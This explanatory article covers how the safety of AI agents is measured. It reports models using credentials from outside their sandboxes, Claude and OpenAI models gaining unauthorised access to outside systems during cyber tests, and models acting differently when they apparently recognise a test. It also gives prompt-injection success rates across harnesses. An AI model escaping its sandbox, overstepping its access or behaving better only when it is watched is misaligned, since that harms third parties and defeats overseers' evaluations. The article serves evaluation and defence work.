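Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, described the improvement as a result from controlled tests. Help Net Security gave the figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the models used credentials or files from outside it in these shares of scenarios:

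| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is more than twelvefold. If the sandboxes and the harness were the same for each model, the fall is due to the model alone. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to rank them.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. This is higher than the 3.1 per cent probably because getting out and misusing what is there are separate measures. They write that recent models go on to behave in misaligned ways much less often than earlier ones. Both rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the model, so neither applies to ordinary work.

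Siren also measures the effect of changing the software around a fixed model. Anthropic tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking actions before they ran, and giving the model tools for reporting holes in the sandbox. Simple measures like these reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. A reduction of that size would lower a model's rate from 25 per cent of cases to 1 per cent.

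A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. In separate behavioural audits, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports strong signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Until there is one, the 3.1 per cent figure is better evidence of how Mythos 5.2 behaves in tests than of how it behaves in real use.

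### A small calculation

The first two factors of the PocketOS formula are enough to interpret these results. Let $r$ be the share of tasks in which the model requests a harmful action, and $e$ the share of those requests that the harness executes. Over $n$ tasks, the expected number of harmful actions is

$$n \times r \times e$$

The numbers below are invented, and the calculation makes four assumptions:

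- A task contains at most one harmful request.
- Every harmful request that runs does the same amount of damage.
- Each model makes harmful requests at the same rate in both harnesses.
- Each harness executes the same share of harmful requests from both models.

For 10,000 tasks, the expected numbers of harmful actions are:

| | Permissive harness, executes 90% | Strict harness, executes 5% |
|---|---|---|
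| Model A, harmful requests in 2% of tasks | 180 | 10 |
| Model B, harmful requests in 0.2% of tasks | 18 | 1 |

Model B is ten times safer than model A in either harness, but model A is safer in the strict harness than model B is in the permissive one.

The table also shows why "how much of the risk comes from the model?" has no single answer. If a company starts with 180 harmful actions and changes the model first, the new model removes 162 and the new harness then removes 17. If it changes the harness first, the new harness removes 170 and the new model removes only 9. Either order leaves one harmful action, but the first change accounts for most of the reduction. It is more accurate to say that changing the model reduces the number of harmful actions by a factor of 10 and changing the harness reduces it by a factor of 18.

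The last two assumptions are the weakest. The system prompt results suggest that a harness can change $r$, because instructions reduced successful attacks without blocking anything. RAS-Eval measures only harmful effects, which depend on both $r$ and $e$, so we can't tell from its figures whether Qwen made fewer harmful requests in Hermes or Hermes carried out fewer of them.

The share $e$ can also depend on the model. Suppose that model B's rare harmful requests look so much like legitimate work that the strict harness executes 60 per cent of them. The expected number of harmful requests executed then rises from 1 to 12, which is worse than model A's 10. A more capable model might well produce such requests, so a harness tested with a less capable model needs to be tested again with the more capable one.

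### "It only produces text"

A language model only produces text, but that rules out danger only if nothing acts on the text, which means that $e$ is zero in the calculation. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of agent security, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) locate the danger at the point where internal decisions become real actions. It begins when a system treats the model's output as ready to execute without enough checks.

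Two sets of security tests show how easily $e$ can rise above zero. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the open internet. In a sealed simulation, the same output would not have reached anyone else's computer.

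In the other case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access while testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In both cases the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases, so the incidents don't measure how often the released products would take such actions.

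A narrower version of the argument is sound. A model connected only to a chat window can't delete a folder by itself, and removing an agent's tools is a good way to prevent that kind of damage. Some risk remains even then, because a person can follow bad advice or paste harmful code into a terminal. The faulty vLLM parser also ran code from a tool call before any client had approved it.

Counting every harmful request as harm is the opposite mistake. Fu and colleagues separate three events: the model attempts a risky action, the action runs, and the consequence occurs. For example, a hidden script that uses `curl` to download malware has no effect on a computer without `curl`.

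### Scores for models and scores for products

Developers often publish safety results under a model's name, but those results don't necessarily apply to every product built on that model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference. Measuring how often Mythos helps with dangerous requests in those fields would therefore be a poor guide to how often Fable does.

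The harness can even reverse a ranking. In RAS-Eval, indirect prompt injection succeeded at these rates:

| Harness | Mistral-Small-3.2 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 52.0% | 72.5% |
| OpenCode | 51.0% | 34.5% |

Mistral looked safer than Qwen in AutoGen but less safe in OpenCode, so someone who tested in only one harness would choose a different model depending on which one they used. With 200 tasks for each combination of model and harness, both gaps are too large to dismiss as luck. Mistral met more than 60 per cent of the tasks' requirements in both harnesses, so the reversal doesn't come from an agent that had stopped working.

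OpenAI has reported an even larger effect. In July 2026, its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised some of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. The tests lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's released products. Gertler and colleagues recount that OpenAI then built a test of how readily its models compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with a production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate of such compromises by more than 100-fold.

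This result is a good reason to distrust safety scores measured in a research harness, whether they look alarming or reassuring. It doesn't show that a production harness makes agents in general 100 times safer, because it comes from one test by the company that sells the models, and that test changed the harness and the system prompt together.

A model's capabilities depend on the harness too. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of mobile app development in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2 per cent) in OpenCode and six (12 per cent) in Cursor. With so few tasks solved, the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, a model tested in a weak harness can seem unable to do something dangerous that it could do in a better one.

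Gertler and colleagues recommend that benchmark reports identify the model and the harness configuration. A company choosing a model can reasonably use published scores to make a shortlist. It should then run the candidates in its own harness, with its own tools and permissions, and repeat the test when any of these change.
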